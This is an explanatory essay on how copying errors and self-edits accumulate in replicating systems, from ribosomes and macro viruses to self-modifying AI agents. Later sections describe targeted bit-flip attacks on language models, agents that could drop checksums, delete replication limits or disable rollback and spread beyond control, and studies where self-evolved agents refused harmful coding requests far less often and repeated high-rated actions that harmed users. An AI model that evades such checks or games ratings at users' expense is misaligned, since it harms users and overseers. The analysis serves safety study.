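The accuracy of protein production seems to affect how long animals live, even without a runaway build-up of errors. Shcherbakov and colleagues gave mice a mutation that makes ribosomes less accurate, and the mice aged early and died sooner. In *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan* (2021), Martinez-Miguel and colleagues reported that a mutation for greater accuracy lengthened life in yeast, worms and flies. But greater accuracy isn't always better. *Mitochondrial mistranslation modulated by metabolic stress causes cardiovascular disease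 and reduced lifespan* describes mice with unusually accurate ribosomes in their mitochondria, which died early of heart failure, while mice with error-prone ones lived about as long as normal. Its explanation is that the speed of protein production mattered more than its accuracy.

Removing faulty proteins may matter as much as making fewer of them. In *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced one yeast gene with another strain's version, which cut translation errors by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%. The gene helps deliver proteins to the vacuole, where yeast breaks them down, and a drug that blocks the breakdown weakened the effect. Their wider evidence is less firm because, across the yeast strains they bred, accuracy and lifespan correlated only after they set aside the shorter-lived half, though their model had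 predicted this.

### Why bodies wear out

Thomas Kirkwood's *Evolution of ageing* (1977) proposed an explanation for why bodies decay even though cells can keep errors low. It is now known as the disposable soma theory (the soma is the body apart from the cells that produce eggs and sperm). Accuracy and repair use energy that an animal could put into offspring. Suppose that predators and cold kill half of a species every year. However well its members repair themselves, only about one in a thousand will reach the age of ten. Repairs that help only after that age add almost nothing to the number of offspring, yet every young animal has to use energy on them. Selection therefore favours a body that lasts about as long as the animal would probably survive such dangers. The cells that become eggs and sperm need better care, because their faults pass to every later generation.

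Kirkwood thought this supported Orgel, because body cells that spend less energy on accuracy might fall into a runaway build-up of errors that reproductive cells avoid. The later measurements count against the runaway, but the argument about energy doesn't depend on it. If that argument is right, animals with safer lives should put more energy into accuracy. Naked mole rats, which live underground and can reach thirty years or more, make proteins with nearly ten times fewer errors than mice, according to *Protein synthesis and quality control in aging*, but that compares only two species. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* (Ke and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 rodent species and found that longer-lived ones misread the genetic code less often. It found no such link for reading past stop signals, the error that Böttger and colleagues measured.

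The theory also relies on a barrier between the body and the reproductive cells, which lets an animal neglect its body without damaging the genes it passes on. Agents have a weaker barrier, since their notes can carry a process's mistakes to later copies. Neglecting repair is therefore riskier for agents, even though replacing a faulty process with a fresh copy takes few resources.

Copying well and repairing well are separate abilities, and living things show every combination of them.

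| | Repairs itself well | Repairs itself badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies itself well** | A bacterium copies its DNA accurately, mends it and replaces its proteins | An adult mayfly lays sound eggs but can't feed, and it dies within days |
| **Copies itself badly or not at all** | A sterile worker ant heals wounds and replaces worn-out proteins but has no offspring | Poliovirus copies its genome with many errors, and a damaged particle can't mend itself |

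Poliovirus persists although it copies and repairs its genome badly, because an infected cell releases thousands of particles and those with serious faults infect nothing. Selection among copies removes the damage that a bacterium would have to repair. A worker ant does not copy herself, so any fault her repairs miss stays with her until she dies. She also gets less repair than her mother. In the black garden ant, a queen can live more than twenty years, while workers, which hatch from the same kind of egg, usually live one or two.

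## Exact file copies: why the error threshold barely applies to them

Poliovirus makes about one copying error per genome and survives because it produces so many particles that it can lose most of them. A computer copying a weights file makes far fewer errors for the file's length, and software can check each copy and delete any faulty one before it runs.

### The threshold for a weights file

A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fills a file of 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. If copying leaves one uncorrected error per 10^15 bits, a copy has 0.008 errors on average, and about 992 copies in a thousand are perfect. Manufacturers quote about this rate of unreadable bits for large hard drives. The assumption is pessimistic, because drives usually report such failures instead of returning wrong data.

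Eigen's limit on length is ln σ divided by the error rate per digit. With σ = 2, the limit is about 7 × 10^14 bits, nearly 90 times the file's length. If sound agents leave two viable copies and faulty ones 1.8, as in the earlier example, it is still 13 times the file's length. Even a 1% advantage would put the limit just above what the file needs. The real margin is wider, because not every bit is vital.

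| Inherited record | Digits | Errors per digit copied | Expected errors per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poliovirus genome | 7,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75 |
| *E. coli* genome | 4.6 million | 1 in a billion | 0.005 |
| Weights file, unchecked | 8 trillion | 1 in 10^15 | 0.008 |
| Weights file, 32-bit checksum | 8 trillion | about 2 in 10^25 | 0.000000000002 |

*Biological figures are rounded.*

An unchecked copy of the weights is therefore about as accurate as a bacterium's copy of its DNA, although the file holds nearly a million times as much information. Errors would still add up, to an average of eight flipped bits per copy after a thousand generations, and selection would not remove any that didn't affect reproduction.

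### Checksums and error-correcting codes

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a whole file, and changing the file almost always changes the number. The parent sends its checksum along with the weights. The receiving machine recalculates the checksum from the file it receives and requests another copy if the two differ. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in four billion, and since only 0.8% of copies are corrupt, about two copies in a trillion would have an undetected error. A population of 10,000 agents would take about 50 million generations to produce its first such error, so Muller's ratchet would practically stop. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance of a miss is about one in 10^77. Redoing the corrupt copies adds less than 1% to the copying.

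Each copy has to be checked against the original checksum. If a bit flips while the file is on the parent's disk, and the parent then calculates a new checksum from the damaged file, the offspring's copy will match the new checksum, much as a mismatch becomes permanent if *E. coli* repairs it too late. A lineage can avoid this by passing on the first checksum unchanged.

Error-correcting codes repair damage without a second copy. A common scheme for computer memory stores eight extra bits with every 64. Seven of them each record whether a particular selection of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every bit belongs to a different combination of selections, so if one bit flips, the records that no longer match identify it. The eighth extra bit covers the whole group and allows the code to detect two flipped bits, though not to repair them. Suppose each bit has one chance in 10^12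 of flipping between checks. Without the code, a one-terabyte file would have about eight flipped bits at each check. With it, the chance that any group in the file has two flips is about three in ten billion, provided that flips are independent.

These guarantees cover only copies that should be identical. An agent that rounds its weights to fewer bits to fit a smaller machine changes nearly all of them at once, so the copy won't match the original's checksum. The rounding errors needn't accumulate, because rounding the weights again to the same set of values doesn't change them. The lineage loses some precision once and then copies the rounded weights exactly.

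### What a flipped bit does to a model

Some errors will get through wherever an agent skips the checks. To measure the harm such errors do, Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and ran them on 13 tests. Averaged over the models, a flip in the weights lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice tests by at most 1.9 percentage points. On a test of writing short programs, accuracy fell from 42.4% to as low as 37.4%. Flips in a temporary result, which affect the working system but not the stored record, lowered multiple-choice accuracy by up to 4.25 points, mostly when they came just before the first word of the answer.

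The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. The models in this experiment stored each number in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets its size. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by less than a tenth of a percent. In the 8-bit format assumed above, a flip can't push a weight much outside the range of the other weights, so the worst damage is smaller.

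Bits that ruin the model when flipped also seem to be rare in that format. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a model with 125 million parameters, at an error rate of three per 10,000 bits, which is 300 billion times the rate assumed for the weights file. Each trial must have flipped about 200,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 its ability to predict text collapsed, and the researchers traced some of the collapses to a single bit. If every collapse came from one bit, about one bit in four million could ruin the model on its own. If the same proportion held for the trillion-parameter file, unchecked copying would ruin it about once in 500 million attempts, though nobody has measured whether it holds for a model that large.

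Someone who looks for the worst bit can do far more damage. The attack in *SBFA* (2025) pushes several well-known models below chance on two tests by changing a single bit. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) used five search methods to pick 64 bits each in three models, then flipped them one at a time. Depending on the method and the model, 0 to 62 of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of one method's flips made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions but lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth. An agent that tested its copies only by their scores could accept a copy with this damage, but a checksum would detect it.

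### The argument that digital replicators need not evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competing replicators don't automatically evolve. He was writing about imagined molecular machines, but his reasoning applies to any replicator with a digital record.

The argument starts from an equation by the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next equal to the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, or how much the two vary together. Suppose 1% of a population has a trait that lets its carriers leave 10% more copies. About 1.1% of the next generation will have it. If no member has the trait, or all do, the covariance is zero and nothing changes, however strong the competition. Competition for scarce resources is therefore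 not enough for selection. The replicators must also differ in ways that affect reproduction and persist through many generations.

The next premise is that an engineer can remove nearly all the differences. Yudkowsky took up a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each machine's instructions so that flipping one bit scrambles all of them. A copying error would then produce a machine that doesn't work, whereas without encryption it might produce one that works slightly differently. In error-threshold terms, every mutation would be lethal, so no mutant would survive to displace the master sequence.

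Compressed weights already partly do this. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one flipped bit altered a single weight in an uncompressed block of Llama-3-8B. In simulations of two heavily compressed formats, one flip altered 7.31 million weights in the first and 16.77 million, practically the whole block, in the second. Any protection against evolution is a side effect of these formats, and a scrambled block may not stop the agent. A checksum that blocks a damaged copy from starting would be more dependable.

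Yudkowsky conceded that errors could also pass from machine to machine outside the instructions. A robot arm that misses an atom might build another arm with the same defect, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. But if the defect shortened copying from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, Yudkowsky replied, the difference in fitness would be about one part in 100 million, far too small to matter. That example assumes a tiny benefit, and software can gain much more from one change, as the agent that loses its instruction to stop after five copies does.

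The last premise is that copying continues for many generations. Replicators that run out of room stop reproducing unless some die and free up space. A single agent could fill ten million machines in about 24 doublings, while a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread in Yudkowsky's example.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman extend the argument from copying to preservation, asking whether advanced AI could keep an institution's aims fixed for a very long time. They argue that AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, that error correction could keep the stored version accurate, and that copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. An institution built this way could remain stable until a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents disrupted it. The storage claim is the strongest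 part of their case. For example, a code can spread a file over 20 disks so that any ten are enough to rebuild it. If each disk has a 1% chance of failing before someone replaces it, the chance of losing the file is around one in 10^17.

Copying files exactly may not keep an AI's aims stable. If its goals sat in a separate file, it could learn without changing that file. In present models, the weights that hold knowledge also shape behaviour, so further training may change a model's aims. A population could store an entire early agent and restart it occasionally to judge its descendants, but that agent would have to understand successors that might know much more than it did.

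### Word viruses that kept spreading after corruption

Copying errors did change digital replicators in the 1990s, when macro viruses spread through Microsoft Word documents. A macro virus is a set of macros, small programs inside a document, that copies itself into other documents. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the antivirus researcher Dave Chess reported that virtually all of the more than 70 known variants of one virus, NPAD, came from simple corruption. Random garbage overwrites part of a macro, perhaps because of a software bug, and the damaged virus may still spread. About half of NPAD's 100 lines had nothing to do with copying and seldom ran, so damage there rarely stopped the virus from spreading.

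Viruses written in machine code, the raw instructions that a processor runs, rarely survived accidental changes. They were small and tightly packed, and a changed byte usually disabled them. Vesselin Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, explains why viruses written in Word's macro language survived such changes more often. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a corrupted line caused no error until Word reached it. Virus writers often included a command that told Word to skip any line that failed. Many had also pasted the same copying code into several macros, which left working copies when one broke.

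Some changes came from faulty copying code rather than random corruption. A bug in the Rapi virus left out some of its macros when a user saved a document in the ordinary way. The reduced version soon lost more, and an infected document went from seven macros to three. The three-macro version copied itself without further loss, like the agent whose script omits a folder once and has nothing left to omit. Antivirus software accidentally produced another variant. On a machine with two viruses, a program that recognised only one of them deleted macros by name and left one macro of the other, Dzt, which could still spread alone.

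In a widespread virus called CAP, one macro held all the copying code and the others mostly just called it. Bontchev found that the others could be corrupt, missing or taken from unrelated programs, and that only the main macro seemed constant. This fits the idea that selection removed damage to copying and little else, though no one measured how often each kind of damage arose. There is much less evidence that changes like these improved viruses. Chess described a hypothetical virus that might spread better after losing the silly message it displayed, but expected deliberately written viruses to matter far more than evolved ones.

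Reading a macro's text wasn't always enough to find the damage. Later versions of Word usually kept both readable text and a compiled version of each macro, and Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), a reprint of a 1999 article, notes that the compiled version could run even if the text was missing. A virus that checked each copy against the original's checksum and didn't run if they differed would have produced none of these accidental variants. Designers therefore have to build in exact copying, because a digital format doesn't guarantee it.

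### What exact copying leaves open

Yudkowsky's conditions are for building complex adaptations over many generations. A reader's comment on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* objects that one change can be enough to cause harm. A single mutation could start an exponential spread if it breaks the circuit that stops a machine from replicating. Checksums protect well against this when the change is a copying error. A billion copies with a 32-bit checksum would contain about 0.002 undetected errors in total, and an error would still have to hit the right spot. Checksums would not stop an agent from deleting its replication limit while editing its own instructions.

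Exact copying also cannot keep an agent suited to its surroundings. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that some outside change, such as a new login procedure, permanently breaks the agents' way of installing copies. A lineage that never changes has about a 5% chance of lasting five years. A million identical agents have the same chance as one, because the change that stops one stops them all. Lineages that can edit themselves might find another way to install copies, and those that did would replace the exact copiers over time. Selection between lineages could therefore favour the ability to change even when exact copying takes few resources.

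The checking code is itself part of the record, so an agent may be able to edit it, and dropping the check could even give its lineage an advantage. If reading a terabyte back for a separate check takes about 17 minutes and a generation lasts three days, skipping the check shortens the generation by 0.4%. About 0.8% of copies would then contain an error, but if one error in a thousand stopped a copy from reproducing, only 0.0008% of copies would fail for that reason. Selection would therefore favour lineages that skip the check, unless checking added almost no time, as can happen when a program calculates the checksum while the data arrive. Losing the check would do little harm to the weights for a long time, but the same routine may also protect the scaffold and notes, where changes are far more common.

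Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who doubt that anyone can keep advanced AI safe indefinitely, argue that variation would return in other ways. An AI that learns changes its own code or weights, and exact copying preserves those changes too. An AI that builds and maintains its own hardware will also introduce small physical differences. Error correction works for a string of bits on a known channel, but they doubt it extends to higher levels, such as recognising that a correctly transmitted program has a hidden harmful function. They also think selection would act on components. A useful script or a persuasive note could spread from agent to agent even if every agent's weights stayed the same.

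One reply is to have a single AI supervise the others and suppress any part that starts to replicate on its own, as an immune system suppresses tumours. Someone would have to build this supervisor on purpose, since selection among the agents wouldn't favour one that protects people at the agents' expense. It would also have to stop every runaway replicator, because a single failure would be enough for one to escape. For present agents, the argument from learning is stronger than the one from hardware, because agents already rewrite their notes and code but don't make their own chips.

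Exact copying also preserves any defect in the original. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes hardware faults that error-correcting codes miss while a model trains. A chip can produce them intermittently, for instance as its temperature or workload changes. In experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, simulated faults of this kind could seriously disrupt training. If such a fault leaves a defect in the finished weights, a checksum calculated afterwards will match the defective file, so every exact copy will pass the check. Selection can't remove the defect either, because every agent has it.

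## Agents that patch themselves: when repairs add more faults than they remove

Checksums catch nearly every copying error, so agents damage their records far more often by editing them than by copying them. For an agent that copies its files exactly, editing is the main source of heritable change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Only 51.3% of the edited agents could still edit code, and the others could neither solve coding tasks nor change themselves again.

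Copying errors are random, but an agent's edits to itself are directed. Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if some signal of success steers its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. If the signal is good, a directed edit should be more likely to help than a random change. One edit can also replace a whole file, where a copying error may flip a single bit, and offspring inherit the result whether it helps or harms.

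The number of edits matters as much as their quality. If an agent edits itself 200 times between copies and 1% of those edits break something, it adds two faults per generation.

### A model of faults and repairs

Self-patching can also remove faults, which exact copying never does. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how adding and removing faults combine. It follows a single lineage, so it leaves out competition between variants.

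Let F be the number of faults in the record, r the share of them that the agent fixes in each generation, and b the number of new ones it adds. Then

F′ = F − rF + b,

and the number of faults settles at b/r. With r = 0.5 and b = 2, a lineage ends up with four faults however many it started with. The repairs can themselves create faults. If each repair adds c new ones on average, the level becomes b / (r(1 − c)), which is eight when c is 0.5. Once c reaches 1, repairs add at least as many faults as they remove, and the number never settles.

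The routine that finds and fixes faults is part of the record too, so faults can make the agent worse at repair, much as Orgel's faulty proteins built faulty machinery. Suppose that each fault lowers the repair rate by k, so that r = r₀ − kF. The number of faults then stops changing where b = (r₀ − kF)F, which gives

F = (r₀ ± √(r₀² − 4kb)) / 2k.

With r₀ = 0.5, b = 2 and k = 0.02, the two solutions are 5 and 20. The lower one is stable, because a lineage with slightly more or fewer than five faults returns to five. The upper one is a tipping point, because a lineage with more than 20 faults repairs itself so badly that new faults outnumber fixes. At 25 faults, repair stops.

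If k is above r₀²/4b, which is about 0.031 here, the equation has no solution and the number of faults rises without limit.

| Generation | Constant r = 0.5 | k = 0.02, starting at 0 | k = 0.02, starting at 22 | k = 0.035, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 29 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 39 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 59 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 79 | 17.4 |
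| 40 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 99 | 37.4 |

*Number of faults, with b = 2 throughout.*

The lineage in the last column shows how late a runaway can become visible. Between generations 10 and 20 it gains less than a quarter of a fault per generation, so an observer might expect its fault count to level off. By generation 30 it has stopped repairing itself and gains two faults every generation.

An agent can fix only so many faults per generation. The number of repairs, (r₀ − kF)F, peaks at r₀²/4k, which is about 3.1 when r₀ is 0.5 and k is 0.02. If the agent adds more faults than that, it can't keep up. Raising b from 2 to 3 moves the stable level from 5 faults to 10 and the tipping point from 20 down to 15, and at b = 4 there is no stable level or tipping point. A modest loss of basic repair skill also matters, because the peak depends on the square of r₀. With b = 2, the stable level disappears once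 r₀ falls below 0.4.

Researchers could estimate all three numbers. To measure b, they would give an agent a sound record, let it work and edit itself for one generation, and count the new faults using tests the agent can't see. To measure r, they would plant known faults and count how many were gone a generation later. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 20 planted faults would show how steeply r falls, which is k. The planted faults would have to resemble those that agents make, since artificial ones may be easier to find. The experiments described below mostly measure how an agent's performance changes overall, which combines the effects of new faults and repairs.

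### Notes that collapse when an agent rewrites them

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so most long-running agents have to shorten their own records. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent replaces its working record with a compressed version and uses only that version afterwards. It may do this many times in one session. Anything the compression omits is lost unless the agent has saved the full record elsewhere.

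Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an extreme case on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. An agent rewrote all of its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens (word fragments) long, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored without any notes.

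That single case doesn't show how often notes collapse. Rewriting them usually helped on this benchmark, where the average of the four scores was 51.9% with rewritten notes and 42.4% without notes.

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by restricting what each edit could change. Their method stores notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. The language model proposes additions or corrections, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so one bad proposal can't erase the rest of the notes. This raised the average to 59.5%. In the model above, the restriction lowers b even if the agent gets no better at finding its own faults.

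It can't correct a wrong lesson, however. On a task of labelling figures in financial reports, the agent scored 70.7% without notes. Itemised notes raised this to 76.7% when the agent could see the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% when it had no reliable feedback. An agent that can't tell whether its last answer was right may write false lessons into its notes and has no good way to find them later. Poor feedback therefore raises b and lowers r.

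### Losing old skills while learning new ones

A correct lesson can also do harm if learning it displaces something the agent still needs. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this capability erosion and tests for it in four parts of an agent: its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows), stored skills, weights and memory.

The workflow test used customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An agent started from a workflow built for simple tasks and revised it in up to three rounds of practice on complex ones. In a parallel run, revisions had to keep features of the original workflow, such as its main goals and output rules. Afterwards the unconstrained agent solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and the constrained one 52.8%. The constrained agent also did better on complex tasks, solving 33.4% against 23.9%, so keeping old skills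 hadn't slowed its learning.

These figures compare two ways of editing and don't measure how much skill either agent lost. The test was also small, with 68 simple tasks and a gap of eight tasks between the two agents. Still, Yu and colleagues identify a plausible cause. The unconstrained agent kept adding steps that checked its own work. Each check was a reasonable repair that could prevent a failure on a long task, but together the checks made the workflow reject valid actions that were slightly unusual and abandon tasks it could still have completed.

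The memory test does compare an agent before and after it takes notes on a new subject. The agent made notes on three areas of mathematics and then on geometry, and its average score on the earlier areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When a rule protected notes that had a record of success, the score was 83.3%. In the tests of skills and weights, agents with similar protection finished between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points ahead of those without it. These losses are small, but they came from only a few changes of subject, and a lineage could go through many more.

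Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect larger edits to do disproportionate harm. Suppose that the agent is already as good at its old tasks as small adjustments can make it. An adjustment of size η towards new tasks then raises the error on old ones by about

½ η² gᵀHg,

where g is the direction in which the new tasks pull and H measures how sensitive the old tasks are to a change in each direction. Doubling the adjustment quadruples the harm, while a change in a direction to which the old tasks are insensitive does none. The derivation assumes smooth adjustments, so it suits weights better than text, where deleting one "not" can reverse an instruction.

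Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, followed agents through longer sequences of 100 to 200 tasks. All the agents used the same unchanging language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks came in blocks of 50, with a different kind in each block, and the researchers retested every kind after each block. By the end of the sequences, agents that stored lessons and looked up the one most similar to the current task scored on average 2.5 points higher than their unedited versions. The average gain was 3.7 points with GEPA, which rewrote part of a prompt that the agent used for every task, and 1.4 points with Meta-Harness, which could edit prompts, notes, skill files and control code.

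Self-editing was therefore a net benefit, but the gains on one kind of task often disappeared during the next. In one sequence, the first block contained requests with missing details, where the agent should ask the user a question. The second contained complete requests, where needless questions counted against it. GEPA raised the score on the first kind by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block, because the agent had replaced its advice to ask with advice to act at once. In another sequence, GEPA cut its database rules from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when a new kind of task arrived, and a four-point gain on one database was gone by the end.

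Some edits also harmed performance on tasks the agent had not yet reached. The prompt GEPA produced after a block of simulated science experiments lowered the score on tool-use tasks in a later block by 5.5 points. Looking up separate lessons avoided overwriting, but the agent retrieved misleading lessons when two kinds of task used similar words and needed opposite behaviour.

Meta-Harness accepted an edit only if it improved the score on a validation set for the current kind of task. In two of the four sequences, this check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without it, average losses on tasks outside the current block rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points in one of those sequences and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the other. In the fault model, such a check lowers b, though Chen and colleagues note that rejecting so many edits also limited how much the agent learned.

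### Code that gets harder to extend

If earlier edits make later ones harder, the repair rate falls as faults accumulate. The experiment that comes closest to testing this for code is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which had 15 language models write programs and then extend them as the requirements grew. It used 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. At every stage the agent received the code from the previous stage but not the conversation that had produced it, much as a copy might inherit its parent's files.

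Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths through them, where a function's complexity is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and duplicated or wasteful code rose in 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of the histories of 473 open-source programs, but the median increase per step was about a fifth of the agents' average. In one run, the main function of a model's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the model added a near-identical branch for each new option instead of writing one piece of code to handle them all.

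The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% between the first stage and the last, and the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold. A positive k would produce both changes. But the later stages were also harder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of worse code.

Better instructions helped mainly at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered erosion in GPT-5.5's code from 0.49 to 0.21, but the code still got worse from stage to stage. The share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 was the only model tested with this prompt whose code improved between the first stage and the last. In terms of the fault model, most agents given the prompt started with fewer faults but gained them at about the same rate as without it.

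These results probably overstate how fast an agent's own code would decay. The standard prompt asked agents only to solve the problem, so they had little reason to tidy the code, and they couldn't see the tests. Newer models have also replaced the strongest ones tested. The comparison with human programmers is still useful, because people have similar incentives to add a quick fix, yet their programs decayed more slowly.

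### Faults that look like improvements

Messy code eventually causes failures that a test can detect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful changes that an agent's usual tests would miss, which they call misevolution. They had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience, with no attempt to weaken its refusals. Then they asked it to write harmful software. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without its notes and 54.4% with them, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

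A similar decline occurred when training changed models' weights. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on problems the models generated themselves, and safety, measured every ten steps, fell gradually. If each generation compared its offspring only with itself, the change might therefore seem too small to matter, even if the total over many generations was large.

In another experiment, the agents had notes on which past actions had earned good ratings. Across 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models of 2025 often repeated actions that had scored well, even when this harmed the user or the business. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths.

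For such faults r is zero, because they register as successes in the signal that guides the agent's repairs. Even a few could matter if they also impair repair. If one new fault in twenty is of this kind in the earlier example, with k = 0.02, they accumulate at one every ten generations. After about 55 generations, the repair rate will be too low for the other faults to have a stable level either. A weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests probably wouldn't impair repair, but a false note about which tests to trust could.

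### Self-edits that improved the agent

The strongest evidence against inevitable decay comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each run began with one simple coding agent with a fixed language model and two tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent agent, which studied its own failures and added a feature to its code. The system then tested the offspring on programming problems. The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

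The gains carried over to a different language model. Most of the changes improved general methods, such as replacing a chosen passage instead of rewriting a whole file, or trying a task several times and picking the best result. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Much of this success depended on an archive, which stored every version that could still edit code. Any stored version could become a parent, though the system favoured those with high scores and few working offspring. A bad edit therefore wasted one round and left the ancestors intact. If an agent always continued from its latest version, and each edit had a 51.3% chance of preserving the ability to edit, it would still be able to edit after ten rounds about once in 800 attempts. In tests, a less extreme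 alternative, which kept only the latest version that could still edit, reached 23% on SWE-bench.

Always choosing the highest-scoring version as the parent gave 39.7%. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so this rule would probably have passed them over. The archive protected the lineage from bad edits and kept versions whose value only became clear later.

The external tests gave feedback that didn't depend on the agent's own judgement. The agents couldn't edit the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so these played a role like the fixed update rule in Gács's proof. But the tests measured only coding, so an agent that had stopped refusing harmful requests, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, could have passed them all.

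Self-editing also contributed. When the original agent made all the edits and never got better at making them, the best result was 39%, and only 32.5% of the offspring could still edit code. Feedback between an agent's condition and its skill at repair can therefore help the agent. As the agents improved, more of their edits left a working agent, so b in the fault model falls as the record gets better.

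In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system so that agents could also rewrite the procedure for proposing edits, which was fixed in the earlier version. They tested each agent on problems it hadn't seen during the run. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the best agents had a median score of 0.71. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without an archive, the median scores on the two tasks were zero and 0.116, respectively.

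Some of the edited agents developed their own memory and records of performance, tools that should raise r. Their editing procedures also helped when the researchers moved them to a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The agents couldn't change how the system evaluated them or, in the main experiments, how it chose parents.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the results of an agent's whole branch of descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness than the agent's own score, though it is still based on test results rather than the number of copies.

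The reported result for each of these systems is the best agent found in a search, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discarded nearly half of the agents it made. These results show that self-editing can produce lasting improvements when something outside the agent tests each version and keeps the old ones. A lineage spreading on its own would have to test its versions and keep the old ones itself, and its edits might remove its ability to do either.

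### Going back to an earlier version

Each stored version in an archive is a reference copy, and the simplest remedy for a bad edit is to return to one. In the fault model, this resets F to its level in the stored version. A lineage with 22 faults is past the tipping point in the example, but if it goes back to a version with 15, ordinary repair will bring it down to five. Regular rollback can also control a lineage that has no stable fault level. For the lineage in the last column of the table, returning to the starting version every 20 generations would keep the number of faults under nine, but each return would discard 20 generations of useful edits.

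Someone has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. Shao and colleagues' coding agent changed over three rounds of note-taking, but only a test of its refusals revealed this. Its success at programming would have given no reason to undo the change.

The agent also needs a test to find the right version. Suppose a fault enters at version 12 and is discovered at version 47. Restoring version 40 would not remove the fault. With a test that detects it, the agent could check a version halfway through the history, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, finding the last sound version in about six checks. Programmers search the histories of their code this way. Without such a test, the agent couldn't tell that version 11 is better than version 40, and a summary of its recent successes might lead it to prefer version 40.

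The way an agent stores what it has learned affects how much it loses when it removes a mistake. If its notes are separate items, it can delete one bad lesson and keep the others. If it has rewritten them as a single text, it may have to restore an earlier version of the whole file, as it usually must when the mistake is in its weights.

Rolling back one agent doesn't repair its copies either, unless they can receive and accept the correction. If every agent makes exactly two copies of itself, a fault discovered five generations after it arose will already have passed to 62 descendants.

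Finally, the agent may be able to edit the mechanism that restores earlier versions, just as it might remove a checksum. Jenny Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the agent can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it. This part would protect only what its designers had thought to test, and few would have thought to check whether notes on fixing software bugs had made an agent more willing to write harmful programs.

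## Experiments with language models that reproduce and mutate

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outside program chose the parents, stored every version and ran the tests. Experiments that Hintze reported in November 2026 come closer to natural selection because the language model itself produces the next generation, and a line that stops producing working offspring dies out. They are the most direct test so far of whether such lineages improve or decay.

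Hintze compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce.

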